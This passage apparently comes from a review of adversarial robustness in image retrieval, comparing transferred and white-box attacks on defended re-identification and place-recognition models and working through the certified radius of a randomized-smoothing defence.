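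The universal perturbations of Yang and colleagues apparently came from the undefended model, so they seem to have been a transferred attack too. At 8/255, they reduced the defended model's mAP on Market from 75.5% to 31.7%, even though it had trained on the same type of attack. Transferred attacks can therefore cause much larger losses than the few points lost with the six surrogates.

### Defences without a transferred test

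Neither ERS nor its proposed replacement, ARS, includes a transferred attack. The scores for EST, ACT, HM and CA-TRIDE on CUB, CARS and SOP therefore support claims about transferred attacks only when combined with Zhou and Patel's argument. That argument is most useful on SOP, where white-box and clean results can be close together.

Kira and colleagues state that they ran neither gradient-free nor transferred attacks on their ARAFT models. Their four checks for gradient masking, all using white-box attacks, make it more likely that the white-box results are close to the worst case. On SuperVLAD, R@1 averaged 71.9% on clean queries and 22.8% under the white-box attack at 4/255. Under a transferred attack with the same budget, it could still fall anywhere between those two figures.

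Place recognition would be a good setting for testing all four cases. The original SuperVLAD and BoQ models are public and use the same DINOv2 backbone, so an attacker has obvious surrogates. One could attack each original and defended model, then apply the perturbations to the other three. The anchor makes the outcome hard to predict. It ties the defended model to the original, which could make their gradients more similar, but it also trains the defended model to map attacked queries back to their original positions.

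Earlier work offers only a hint of how defended models fare against transferred attacks. Kira and colleagues cite experiments by Malone and colleagues in which single-step attacks transferred from another model harmed undefended place recognition systems, but less than attacks on the systems' own features did.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the attack

RetrievalGuard, the certified method of Wu and colleagues, has a guarantee that covers every perturbation within the certified radius, whether it comes from a white-box attack, a transferred attack or a future attack. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of which surrogate an attacker uses.

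Let L be the smoothed model's Lipschitz constant, so that a perturbation of Euclidean length ρ moves the query's vector by at most Lρ. Suppose the nearest correct match is at distance d₁ and the nearest wrong image at a larger distance d₂, and the attacker cannot change the gallery. The perturbation can increase d₁ by at most Lρ and reduce d₂ by at most Lρ. The first result therefore stays correct as long as

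ρ < (d₂ − d₁) / (2L).

A common way to smooth a model is to average the vectors it produces for many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added. If the original vectors have length one and the noise has standard deviation σ, then L is at most about 0.80/σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

An example with made-up distances shows how small the radius can be. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the nearest wrong image is 0.3 farther away than the nearest correct one. L is then at most 1.6, and the radius is about 0.094. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length

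√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52,

which is 16 times the radius. At 8/255, the length is 12.2. Within a radius of 0.094, an attacker could change only about nine values by 8/255 each.

By this calculation, even the largest possible difference between the two distances, 2, would give a radius of only about 0.63 at this noise level, so the certificate could never cover a change of 1/255 to every value. Such a guarantee holds against any surrogate, but only for much smaller perturbations than those in the experiments above. A perturbation larger than the certified radius will not necessarily succeed, since the calculation assumes that the vector moves as fast as the limit allows and in the worst direction.
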